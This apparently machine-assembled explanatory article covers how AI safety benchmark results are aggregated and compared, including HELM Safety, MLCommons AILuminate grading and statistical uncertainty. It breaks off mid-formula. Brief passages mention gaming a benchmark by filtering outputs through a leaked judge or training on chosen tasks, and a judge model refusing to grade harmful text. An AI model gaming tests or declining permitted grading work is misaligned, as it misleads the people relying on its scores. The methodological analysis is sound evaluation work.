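# Combining the results of many safety tests into one comparison of AI models

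## What a safety suite measures and what a summary must answer

A safety suite is a collection of tests that researchers run on the same AI models to measure how often each model gives a harmful answer. Each test is called a task, and might be a set of harmful requests or a set of questions that invite a biased reply. The individual prompts or questions in a task are its items. A task's result is usually a safe-response rate, the share of items on which a model's answer counted as safe. Twenty models and ten tasks produce two hundred such rates. Regulators, developers and companies choosing a model generally want something shorter, so most suites come with an aggregate, which is a single number, rank or grade that summarises a model's results over the whole suite.

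The simplest way to compute an aggregate is to average the rates, and some suites convert the average into a grade. Other methods rank the models on each task and average the ranks, or compare the models two at a time, often with a test of statistical significance. Others use item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard and how informative each question is. These methods can rank the same models differently, even when applied to the same answers.

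### From prompts to a table

The industry consortium MLCommons describes a typical procedure in *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on its safety benchmark of the same name. A program sends each prompt to the model under test, then passes the prompt and response to an evaluator, which marks the response as violating or not violating a written standard. The program then computes the percentage of violations. Human raters would usually judge the responses best, but they are slow and their judgments are hard to repeat, so MLCommons uses a small number of human ratings only to check and improve the automatic evaluator.

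The crudest automatic judge is a program that searches the response for stock phrases of refusal. It costs almost nothing to run, but it can mark an answer as safe when the answer apologises and then complies. Some benchmarks supply a classifier, a model that only sorts responses into safe and unsafe. Others give the response to a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. Researchers have widely reported that this method is unreliable, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). MLCommons uses a group of models that judge together, and it keeps secret which models are in the group. A developer with access to the group could use it to filter a model's output and get a perfect score even if the model were not perfectly safe.

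A judge can also fail to return a verdict. *HELM Safety*, in which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues describe a suite from Stanford University, reports a trial of candidate judges on one weak model's answers to harmful requests. GPT-4o graded all the answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8 per cent and often refused to grade harmful text. The refusals came where the responses were more harmful, so dropping the ungraded answers would make the least safe models look safer than they are.

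Someone then has to decide what counts as safe. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used five-point scores from two language-model judges and counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. A looser cut-off would have produced higher pass rates from the same answers.

The result is a table with one row for each model and one column for each task. Filling in a row requires choosing how the model is accessed, because this can change its results. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives two rates on harmful requests, 94.67 per cent through the bare programming interface and 99.53 per cent on the company's consumer website, where a standing set of instructions steers the model. The first rate is the lowest of the five models compared, while the second is only 0.01 percentage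 points behind the best of four.

### Why the columns are unlike

The columns of such a table look interchangeable, since each holds percentages. They are not. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight well-known benchmarks on up to 192 models and scored each with the judge its makers had prescribed:

| Task | What it tests | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
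| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | phrase search | 520 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | 1,318 |
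| Health-ORSC | harm that depends on context | phrase search | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | text-scoring model | 817 |

The item counts exclude items that every model passed or every model failed. This partly explains why HarmBench has 296 items here and 398 in the work of Stewart and colleagues. Columns with the same name can differ between suites.

A rate from 200 items varies more by chance than a rate from 1,318. Precision can differ widely within one document. In Anthropic's system card, the rate for single harmful requests has a margin of 0.73 points either way, while the rate for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, 60 per cent on the bare interface, has a margin of 14 points.

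Tests differ in whether a higher or lower score is better, which is the easiest difference to fix but still causes mistakes. Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, where higher is better, and in the next table the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declined, where lower is better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues convert all scores so that higher is better before comparing them, so a model earns a point on OR-Bench-Hard by answering. This conversion does not settle whether declining a harmless question is the same sort of safety failure as helping with a harmful one.

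Differences in scale between tests are subtler. In the model pool (the set of models in the comparison) that Stewart and colleagues examined, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three tasks and 0.67 on HarmBench. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, scores can differ only slightly, but each percentage point gained removes a larger share of a model's unsafe answers. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves them, while going from 60 to 61 removes one in forty.

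Judges also differ in strictness. Anthropic grades each type of long conversation against a separate rubric and warns that the scores "should not be compared across categories". A judge that is equally strict with every model does little damage to a comparison within one column, and MLCommons relies on this. It found that evaluator error was its largest source of uncertainty, with safe answers marked unsafe far more often than the reverse, but it grades most models relative to reference models that are subject to the same bias. This works as long as the judge errs about equally often on every model's answers, which might not be true for a model that refuses in an unusual way.

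Unsafe answers also do more harm in some columns than in others, but the percentages don't show this. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), a study from the testing start-up Aymara AI, tested models on ten policies with 25 prompts each. One policy forbids assisting in the abuse of children or animals, and another forbids medical, legal or financial advice without a clear disclaimer. A violation of either policy lowers a model's rate by about the same amount. Scoring this way is normal. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

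### Four questions

MLCommons wants a single top-level grade so that people without technical training can decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. It also publishes grades for each hazard, but the top-level grade is designed for these yes-or-no decisions. However, "which model is safer?" can mean at least four different questions, and their answers can favor different models.

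Someone may want to know which model is safer on average. An average gives a point on every task the same weight, which would be reasonable if the tasks matched the mix of requests a model will receive and the harms were about equally serious. Suites seldom aim to match that mix, because their makers choose tasks to cover many kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of how common harmful requests are in real use, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ roughly tenfold in implied risk.

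Readers may instead want to know which model is safer on most tasks. Counting the tasks each model wins is useful when tasks are scored differently, because it needs no common scale. A strict judge lowers every model's rate on a task but may not change their order. However, a win by one point counts as much as a win by thirty.

A third reader asks how strong the evidence is, and specifically whether the difference could be due to chance. The answer depends on which parts of the testing could have varied. MLCommons lists the choice of prompts, the evaluator's mistakes and the randomness in a model's replies as sources of variation. The choice of tasks could be added, since another team would have assembled a different suite.

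The last question is how bad the worst result is. It matters most to anyone who expects hostile users, because an attacker can focus on the task where the model is weakest. In Contreras's table, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks second of twenty by average, at 86.0 per cent, but scores 31.8 on its worst task. Grok 3 ranks thirteenth, at 68.7, but scores 40.9 on its worst task, so anyone who cares only about the worst result would prefer it. But the worst result is hard to measure reliably. After Contreras removed prompts with inconsistent scoring, five of the ten tasks had 22 items left, and on 22 items the gap between 31.8 and 40.9 per cent is two answers.

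### Null hypothesis, p-value, confidence interval and power

Suppose two models each answer 200 harmful requests, and the first is safe on 188 (94 per cent) and the second on 190 (95 per cent). To judge whether chance could explain the difference, statisticians test an assumption called the null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no real difference. In this example, it means that both models would have the same safe-response rate over an endless supply of such requests.

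The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses the importance of those other assumptions. A small p-value may mean that the models differ, but it may also mean that the items were not a fair sample, or that someone ran many comparisons and reported the striking one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. For 188 against 190, a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.66, so a gap like this is common between equally safe models. For 176 against 120 (88 and 60 per cent), the p-value is below one in a billion.

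A confidence interval is the range of differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers computed 95 per cent intervals many times under valid assumptions, 95 per cent of them would contain the true value. In the first comparison, the interval runs from about 3.5 points in favour of the first model to 5.5 in favour of the second. In the other, it runs from about 20 to 36 points, all in favour of the same model. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows how large the difference might be as well as whether zero is plausible. Safety benchmarks should report intervals more often, but Yu and colleagues found that they typically report only a rate.

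Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. With 200 items per model, the power to detect a true difference between 94 and 95 per cent is about 7 per cent. Reaching the customary 80 per cent would take more than 8,000 items per model, six times the longest task that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found such weak tests widespread in research on language systems. It also warned that when a small experiment does produce a significant improvement, the measured improvement is likely to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse its direction.

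People misread all of these quantities. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that even people with advanced statistical education make the same errors. Three of these errors apply directly to safety tables.

One mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.66 does not make it 66 per cent likely that two models are equally safe, because the calculation assumes that they are. Another mistake is to confuse significance with importance. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, for the American Statistical Association, 2016) points out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. On a task with a hundred thousand items, a difference too small for any user to notice could be statistically significant.

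The remaining error is to treat a non-significant result as proof of equality. The average scores of the best and worst models in Contreras's table differ by 34 points, but no pair of the twenty models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Contreras attributes this to the small number of tasks, ten for each model, and expects a larger set to reveal real differences. The results cannot confirm that expectation, but they do not support the claim that the twenty models are equally safe either.

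### An invented example

The table below gives invented safe-response rates, in per cent, for three models on five tasks. Higher rates are safer. Model C is a variant of model A that scores one percentage point lower on every task.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 95 | 93 | 88 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 96 | 94 | 60 | 72 |
| C | 93 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 89 |

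Model B beats model A on three of the five tasks, by one point each, and loses the other two by 28 and 18 points. If each task had 200 items, B would win by two answers on each of the three tasks and lose by 56 and 36 answers on the other two.

That does not settle the choice in favor of A, because the table does not show what the tasks contain. Suppose tasks 1 to 3 contain requests for help with weapons that could kill thousands, and tasks 4 and 5 contain requests for insulting jokes. A buyer who believed that B's one-point leads were real might gladly accept the jokes. If tasks 4 and 5 instead concerned suicide and child abuse, the same buyer would not consider B at all. Model C has no effect on how A or B answered any of the tasks.

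Which is safer, A or B?

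## Averages and grades

A is safer than B by the arithmetic mean, which adds a model's safe-response rates and divides by the number of tasks. A scores (94 + 95 + 93 + 88 + 90) / 5 = 92.0, B scores 83.4 and C scores 91.0. B scores one point higher than A on each of three tasks but a combined 46 points lower on the other two, which leaves it 43 points behind in total, or 8.6 per task.

This calculation treats a point on any task as worth the same as a point on any other. The general formula makes that choice visible:

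M = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here s₁ to sₘ are the model's rates on m tasks, and the weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1. The plain mean sets every weight to 1/m. If tasks 1 to 3 share one weight and tasks 4 and 5 share a smaller one, B overtakes A when the larger weight is more than 46/3 (about 15) times the smaller. A buyer who considers the harms in tasks 1 to 3 a hundred times worse than the others should therefore prefer B, if its small leads on those tasks are real.

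### Counting tasks or counting items

Instead of averaging the task scores, researchers can pool the items by dividing the total number of safe answers by the total number of answers. Pooling is a weighted mean in which each task's weight is its share of the items. Test writers therefore set how much each task counts when they choose how many questions to write for it, perhaps without meaning to.

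Suppose tasks 1 to 3 have 1,000 items each, while tasks 4 and 5 have 50 each. A gives 2,909 safe answers out of 3,100 (93.8 per cent) and B gives 2,916 (94.1 per cent), so B is now ahead. Each long task has 20 times the weight of a short one, and B takes the lead once that ratio passes 15.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports both calculations for ten recent models. The suite combines 26 benchmarks on how chatbots affect their users, and 349 of its criteria concern harmful behaviour that a model should avoid. Two of the benchmarks supply 183 of those criteria, so they make up more than half of the pooled score. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second when every conversation counts equally, at 66.3 per cent, and fourth when every benchmark counts equally, at 58.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 moves from fourth to second. Only 0.8 points separate second place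 from fourth in the second ranking, so the change in order means little. On the criteria for beneficial behaviour, both methods put the ten models in the same order.

A drawback of averaging tasks is that a short task counts as much as a long one, even though chance affects the short task's score more. In a suite of five tasks, one changed answer moves the overall mean by 0.2 points if the task has 100 items, but by 0.02 points if it has 1,000.

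### HELM Safety

Stanford's HELM Safety suite averages each model's scores across tasks. Kaiyom and colleagues released version 1.0 in November 2024 with results for 24 models on five tasks. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that invite social bias. SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt harmful requests, HarmBench contains a wider range of them, and Anthropic Red Team reuses attacks that testers wrote to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model that refused everything would lose points.

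The score on BBQ is the share of correct answers. On the other four tasks it is the average rating from two language-model judges. Kaiyom and colleagues put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and took the mean of the five, which gives each task 20 per cent of the weight. Pooling would have produced very different weights:

| Task | Items listed in v1.0 | Weight if pooled | Items run in v1.17.0 | Weight if pooled |
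|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | 59.5% | 999 | 33.9% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 | 39.6% | 995 | 33.8% |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.5% | 450 | 15.3% |
| HarmBench | 321 | 0.3% | 400 | 13.6% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 3.4% |

The listed counts describe the original datasets, but the models answered far fewer questions. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, limits each task to 1,000 items in its instructions, *Reproducing Leaderboards*. The counts for the later version come from Stanford AIMS, a lab that publishes the individual answers. Its *BBQ* page lists 999 items and 81 models, and companion pages cover *Anthropic Red Team*, *XSTest*, *HarmBench* and *SimpleSafetyTests*.

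Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the scores of six models in version 1.16.0:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
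| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Llama 4 Maverick beats DeepSeek R1 by about 0.04 on the task mean. Pooling by the listed counts would put R1 ahead, 0.964 to 0.949, because its lead on BBQ would outweigh its much worse result on HarmBench. Pooling by the items actually run puts Llama ahead again, 0.918 to 0.896.

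Although the tasks have equal weights, HarmBench largely decides the ranking, because the six models' scores span 0.58 on HarmBench and no more than 0.08 on any other task. Ranking the models on HarmBench alone would only swap Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are 0.01 apart on that task.

Leaving a task out of the suite gives it a weight of zero, which can matter as much as the weights of the tasks included. Kaiyom and colleagues included only the ordinary version of HarmBench in their overall mean, but they also ran nine models on a version that adds automatically generated text designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary version (0.913 to 0.849) but lower on the attacked version (0.625 to 0.765).

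HELM's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards. The suite had already become much less useful for telling models apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, shows mean scores between 0.90 and 0.98 for most models released in 2024 and 2025. When scores are this close, a small change in the weights can easily reorder the models.

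### Rescaling the scores

HELM's rescaling is fixed in advance. On a judged task, 1 stands for the best rating on the judge's scale and 0 for the worst, whatever the other models score. Another common method, called min-max normalisation, takes its end points from the models in the comparison:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The best model on each task receives 1, the worst receives 0, and the rest fall in between. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, uses this formula because its tasks have different units and lower values are better on some of its measures. Safe-response rates already share a scale from 0 to 100, so there is less reason to rescale them. Someone might still rescale them to keep one task with widely spread scores from deciding the ranking.

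Applied to the invented models, the formula gives these means:

| Model | Plain mean | Min-max, A and B only | Min-max, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 83.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 91.0 | – | 0.38 |

With only two models, the winner of each task gets 1 and the loser gets 0, however large the margin. B wins three of the five tasks, so it comes first. When C is added, it is the worst model on tasks 1 to 3, which raises A's score on each of them from 0 to 0.5. A then overtakes B, even though the answers from A and B have not changed. C ends up well below B, although C's plain mean is 7.6 points higher.

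Rescaling the six HELM models' scores this way keeps their order but shrinks some important gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.27 on HarmBench and trails it by 0.03 on XSTest. Because the XSTest scores span only 0.04, the formula turns the 0.03 gap into 0.75 and the 0.27 gap into 0.47. The two models finish almost level, at about 0.73 and 0.71. The published scores have only two decimal places, so much of the stretched XSTest gap could be rounding error.

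### Grading against a reference

MLCommons converts the results of its AILuminate benchmark into grades. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation and unqualified professional advice. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers cannot tune their models to the test. Developers can practise on a second set of the same size. The prompts imitate naive users and users who know basic ways to get round safeguards, but not expert attackers.

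The score is the percentage of violating responses, so a lower score means a safer model. The overall score pools all the responses. Since every hazard has the same number of prompts, pooling gives the same result as averaging the hazard scores.

MLCommons then divides the system's score by that of a reference. To find the reference, it takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse score of the two. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn "Good" or better, since one has a ratio of exactly 1 and the other has a ratio no higher. *AILuminate* sets these thresholds:

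| Grade | Rule | If the reference has 4% violations | If the reference has 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% violations | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference | up to 2% | up to 0.75% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times | between 2% and 6% | between 0.75% and 2.25% |
| Fair | from 1.5 to under 3 times | 6% to under 12% | 2.25% to under 4.5% |
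| Poor | 3 times or more | 12% or more | 4.5% or more |

A system with 3 per cent violations is "Good" against the first reference and "Fair" against the second. Only "Excellent" does not depend on the reference. It allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses, and MLCommons set it beyond the reach of current systems to encourage progress. A system with exactly three times the reference's violations is "Poor" under the paper's rule, but on the MLCommons website only systems with more than three times as many get that grade.

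MLCommons calculates how far judge error could move a score in each direction, based on how often the judge labels unsafe answers as safe and safe answers as unsafe. The error band can span more than one grade, and it is wider for systems with more violations. It doesn't include the other sources of uncertainty that MLCommons names.

Comparing every system with a reference scored by the same judge reduces the bias but does not remove it, because false alarms add a similar amount to every score and so pull each system's ratio to the reference towards 1. Suppose the true violation rate is 2.5 per cent for the reference, 1 per cent for one system and 4.5 per cent for another. The true ratios are 0.4 and 1.8, so the systems should be graded "Very Good" and "Fair". If the judge catches every violation but also flags 2 per cent of safe answers, the measured rates become 4.45, 2.98 and 6.41 per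 cent. The ratios are then 0.67 and 1.44, and both systems are graded "Good".

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems in English, most of them from 2024. Four are "Very Good", including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 2 9b. Eight are "Good", including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two are "Fair", one is "Poor" and none is "Excellent". Mistral Large rises from "Fair" to "Good" when a filter checks its output, so the grade applies to the whole system, including its safeguards. Another edition of the benchmark lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the conditions for inclusion but have no published grade because their developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

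The safety benchmark is still at version 1.0, but MLCommons has added a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. It grades models the same way before and after the attacks. Stanford HAI reports that most models were "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions and that nearly all scored worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. The models are anonymous, so buyers cannot use these results to choose between products. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the whole family of benchmarks has now tested 109 models.

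### How means and grades mislead

Grok 4 has a respectable mean of 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, because it scored at least 0.92 on four easy tasks. An overall grade can hide a failure in the same way. For example, a system that gave violating answers to 30 per cent of the prompts about child sexual exploitation and 0.5 per cent of those about each other hazard would have 355 violations in 12,000 responses. That is just under 3 per cent, so the system would be graded "Good" against a reference with 4 per cent. The grade for that one hazard would reveal the problem, but a buyer who read only the overall grade would miss it.

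Ranking models by their mean score assumes that strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. That is easier to accept for exam subjects than for harms that fall on different people. Ranking models by their weakest task avoids this assumption, and it can change a model's place considerably. *Position* (2026) compared the two methods on 22 models in a HELM suite that measures capabilities. The rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical orders), but at least one model moved by eight places.

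Compensation also makes a mean easier to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tasks a developer must specifically train for to reach first place. If the leader is ahead by Δ on the mean of m tasks, the developer needs mΔ points in total, and can get them from the fewest tasks by choosing those with the most room to improve. In the invented example, B needs 43 points to catch A. Even a perfect score on task 4 would add only 40, so B must improve on at least two tasks. C needs only five points and could get them all by raising its task 4 score from 87 to 92, even if its answers on the other four tasks remained worse than A's.

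Grades add further problems because they can hide large differences between systems and exaggerate small ones. With a reference at 4 per cent, systems with violation rates of 2.1 and 5.9 per cent are both graded "Good", although the second has almost three times as many violations. A system with 6.1 per cent gets a lower grade, although its rate is nearly the same as the 5.9 per cent system's.

The grades also depend heavily on which system serves as the reference. Gemma 2 9b, an accessible model, is graded "Very Good", which means it has at most half the violations of the reference. If MLCommons had used the better of the two accessible systems as the reference, every ratio would have at least doubled, and any "Good" system with a ratio above 0.75 would have dropped to "Fair" or "Poor".

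MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, so an unchanged system could fall from "Good" to "Fair", and a system that halved its violations might keep the same grade. Grades from different years are therefore comparable only if the reference stayed the same, and the published results leave some doubt about when it changes. Stanford HAI lists both Gemma 2 9b and Phi 4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as "Very Good". That should be impossible under the paper's definition, because the worse of the two best accessible systems is the reference and can only be "Good". MLCommons had apparently kept an older reference after Phi 4 became available. This keeps old and new grades comparable, but the standard then doesn't rise as it should under the definition.

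Relative grades can still help buyers without technical training, who cannot easily tell whether a 3 per cent violation rate is good on prompts designed to provoke bad answers. If they learn that small, freely available models do better, they know that a lower rate is achievable. MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk relative to such models, not that a system is free of risk. A reader who wants to know whether a system has improved needs the percentage of violations as well as the grade.

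### The case for the mean

The mean's main advantage is that it reflects the size of differences. B's losses of 28 and 18 points together count 46 times as much as a one-point gain, whereas any method that only counts wins would rank B above A. Someone who thinks the large losses matter more than the small gains has a good reason to use a mean.

With a fixed scale, a model's mean also does not depend on the other models. A scores 92.0 and B scores 83.4 whether or not C takes part, so nobody can change the gap between them by adding or removing other models. Min-max rescaling and the mean win rate (the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks) lack this property. A fixed scale also lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's, as long as the items and the judge stay the same.

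A mean is also easy to check, because anyone with the task scores can try different weights and see whether the ranking changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use financial tools, did this for 13 models and nine measures. When it dropped each measure in turn, the ranking stayed the same in five of the nine cases. When it gave equal weight to the automatically calculated measures and to those scored by a language model, the new ranking had a 0.974 correlation with the original. *FinTrace* also reports that one or two unusually strong results can raise a mean, but affect a median, the middle score, less.

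A median would be a poor remedy in safety testing because it does not reflect extreme failures any more than extreme successes. The median of B's five scores is 94 and A's is 93, so B would rank higher. If B's score on task 4 fell from 60 to zero, its mean would fall by 12 points, but its median would stay the same and B would still rank higher.

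## How uncertain a suite-level difference is

Model A's mean in the invented suite is 8.6 points higher than model B's, but another round of testing would give a different figure. A published margin of error usually covers only one or two of the reasons for this, so its meaning depends on what the calculation allows to vary:

| What varies | Usual method | Claim the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
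| The models' answers | Repeat the same prompts | A is safer on exactly these prompts |
| The items | Standard error, or bootstrap over items | A is safer on further prompts of the same kinds |
| Groups of related items | Clustered standard error | A is safer on new requests, not only new wordings |
| The judge | Several judges, or human checks | A is safer under other reasonable judges too |
| The tasks | Bootstrap over tasks, or a hierarchical model | A is safer on other tasks the suite might have included |

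In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on the difference between the first two rows. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe. Safety testers mostly need claims about the wider universe, since few users will type the suite's own prompts.

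### The margin on a single rate

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if testers drew a fresh set of items. For a safe-response rate p on n independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. For a model that is safe on 95 of 100 items, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points either way. For a model that is safe on 950 of 1,000, it is about 1.4 points, so using ten times as many items cuts the margin to about a third.

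The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The formula works badly close to 100 per cent, where many safety scores lie. If a model answers safely 100 times out of 100, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that more testing could never find a failure.

A model with a true failure rate of f has a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ of getting through n items without a failure. That probability drops to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n, so a clean result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 1.00 on the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests in the HELM table. Even if neither model gave an unsafe answer, either could still fail on about 3 in every 100 requests of that kind.

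In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often intervals from the usual formula contain the true success rate. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time. That average includes many middling rates, for which the formula works fairly well. For a model whose true safe-response rate is 99 per cent, the interval from 100 items contains that rate only about 63 per cent of the time, mainly because the model gets a perfect score in 37 per cent of tests and the interval then has no width.

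Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 95 safe answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent, while the usual formula gives 90.7 to 99.3. For 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3 to 100. The other replacement, a Bayesian method, starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for what the analyst assumes about the rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the resulting interval is similar to Wilson's.

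Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula is fine for tests with thousands of items, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives take almost no extra work. The talk slides *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* criticize Miller's paper more broadly, calling it "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", and recommend generalized linear models, a family of regression methods that can handle pass-or-fail data directly.

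### Running the same items again

A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Miller separates this randomness from the luck of the draw in choosing items:

variance of the mean score = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n

Asking each question K times divides only the within-item part of the variance by K. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per item then cut the total variance by a third, and more repetition could cut it by at most two-thirds.

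The gain from rerunning items can be much smaller in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that differences between items made up 59 to 95 per cent of the variance for several models on a coding benchmark, so unlimited reruns would shrink the standard error by between 3 and 23 per cent. New items are therefore generally a better use of a tester's money than reruns.

Some testers report intervals that count only the variation between reruns, which makes them too narrow for any claim about new prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed a leaderboard of 17 coding agents that uses such intervals. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of agents ranked next to each other. When the intervals also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that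 runs the agents, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Miller advises against reducing uncertainty by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a model gives its most likely answer every time, so an item on which it is unsafe in one attempt out of three may look safe. If the product runs at a higher temperature, the score then doesn't reflect the behavior users will see.

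### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose task 1 of the invented suite has 1,000 items, of which A answers 940 safely and B answers 950 safely. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

or about 1.0 point. The 95 per cent interval would run from 1.0 point in A's favour to 3.0 in B's, which leaves the order open.

But the models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for both. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item removes this shared difficulty. The paired standard error is

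√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. Say that both models are safe on 935 items and both unsafe on 45, while A alone is safe on 5 and B alone on 15. The correlation is then 0.81, the standard error falls to 0.45 points, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points in B's favour. The rates have not changed, but B's lead is now statistically significant.

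Pairing also greatly reduces the number of items a test needs. If the models disagree on only 2 per cent of items, about 1,600 items are enough to distinguish rates of 94 and 95 per cent, instead of more than 8,000. Miller's example requires 969 items to detect a three-point difference with 80 per cent power, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The advantage disappears when two models fail on unrelated prompts. Pairing is impossible if a developer publishes only the final rates, which is a good reason to release the answers to individual items.

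Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use instead of the calculation is too strict. For example, if two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point and lie 3 points apart, their 95 per cent intervals overlap, but the difference is significant. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) recommends calculating an interval for the difference itself.

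### Related items

All of these formulas assume that the items are independent, but test writers often include several versions of the same request. They may disguise a request in ten ways or translate it into ten languages. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten such items provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. The analyst groups the related items and adds a term for how their scores move together:

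SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

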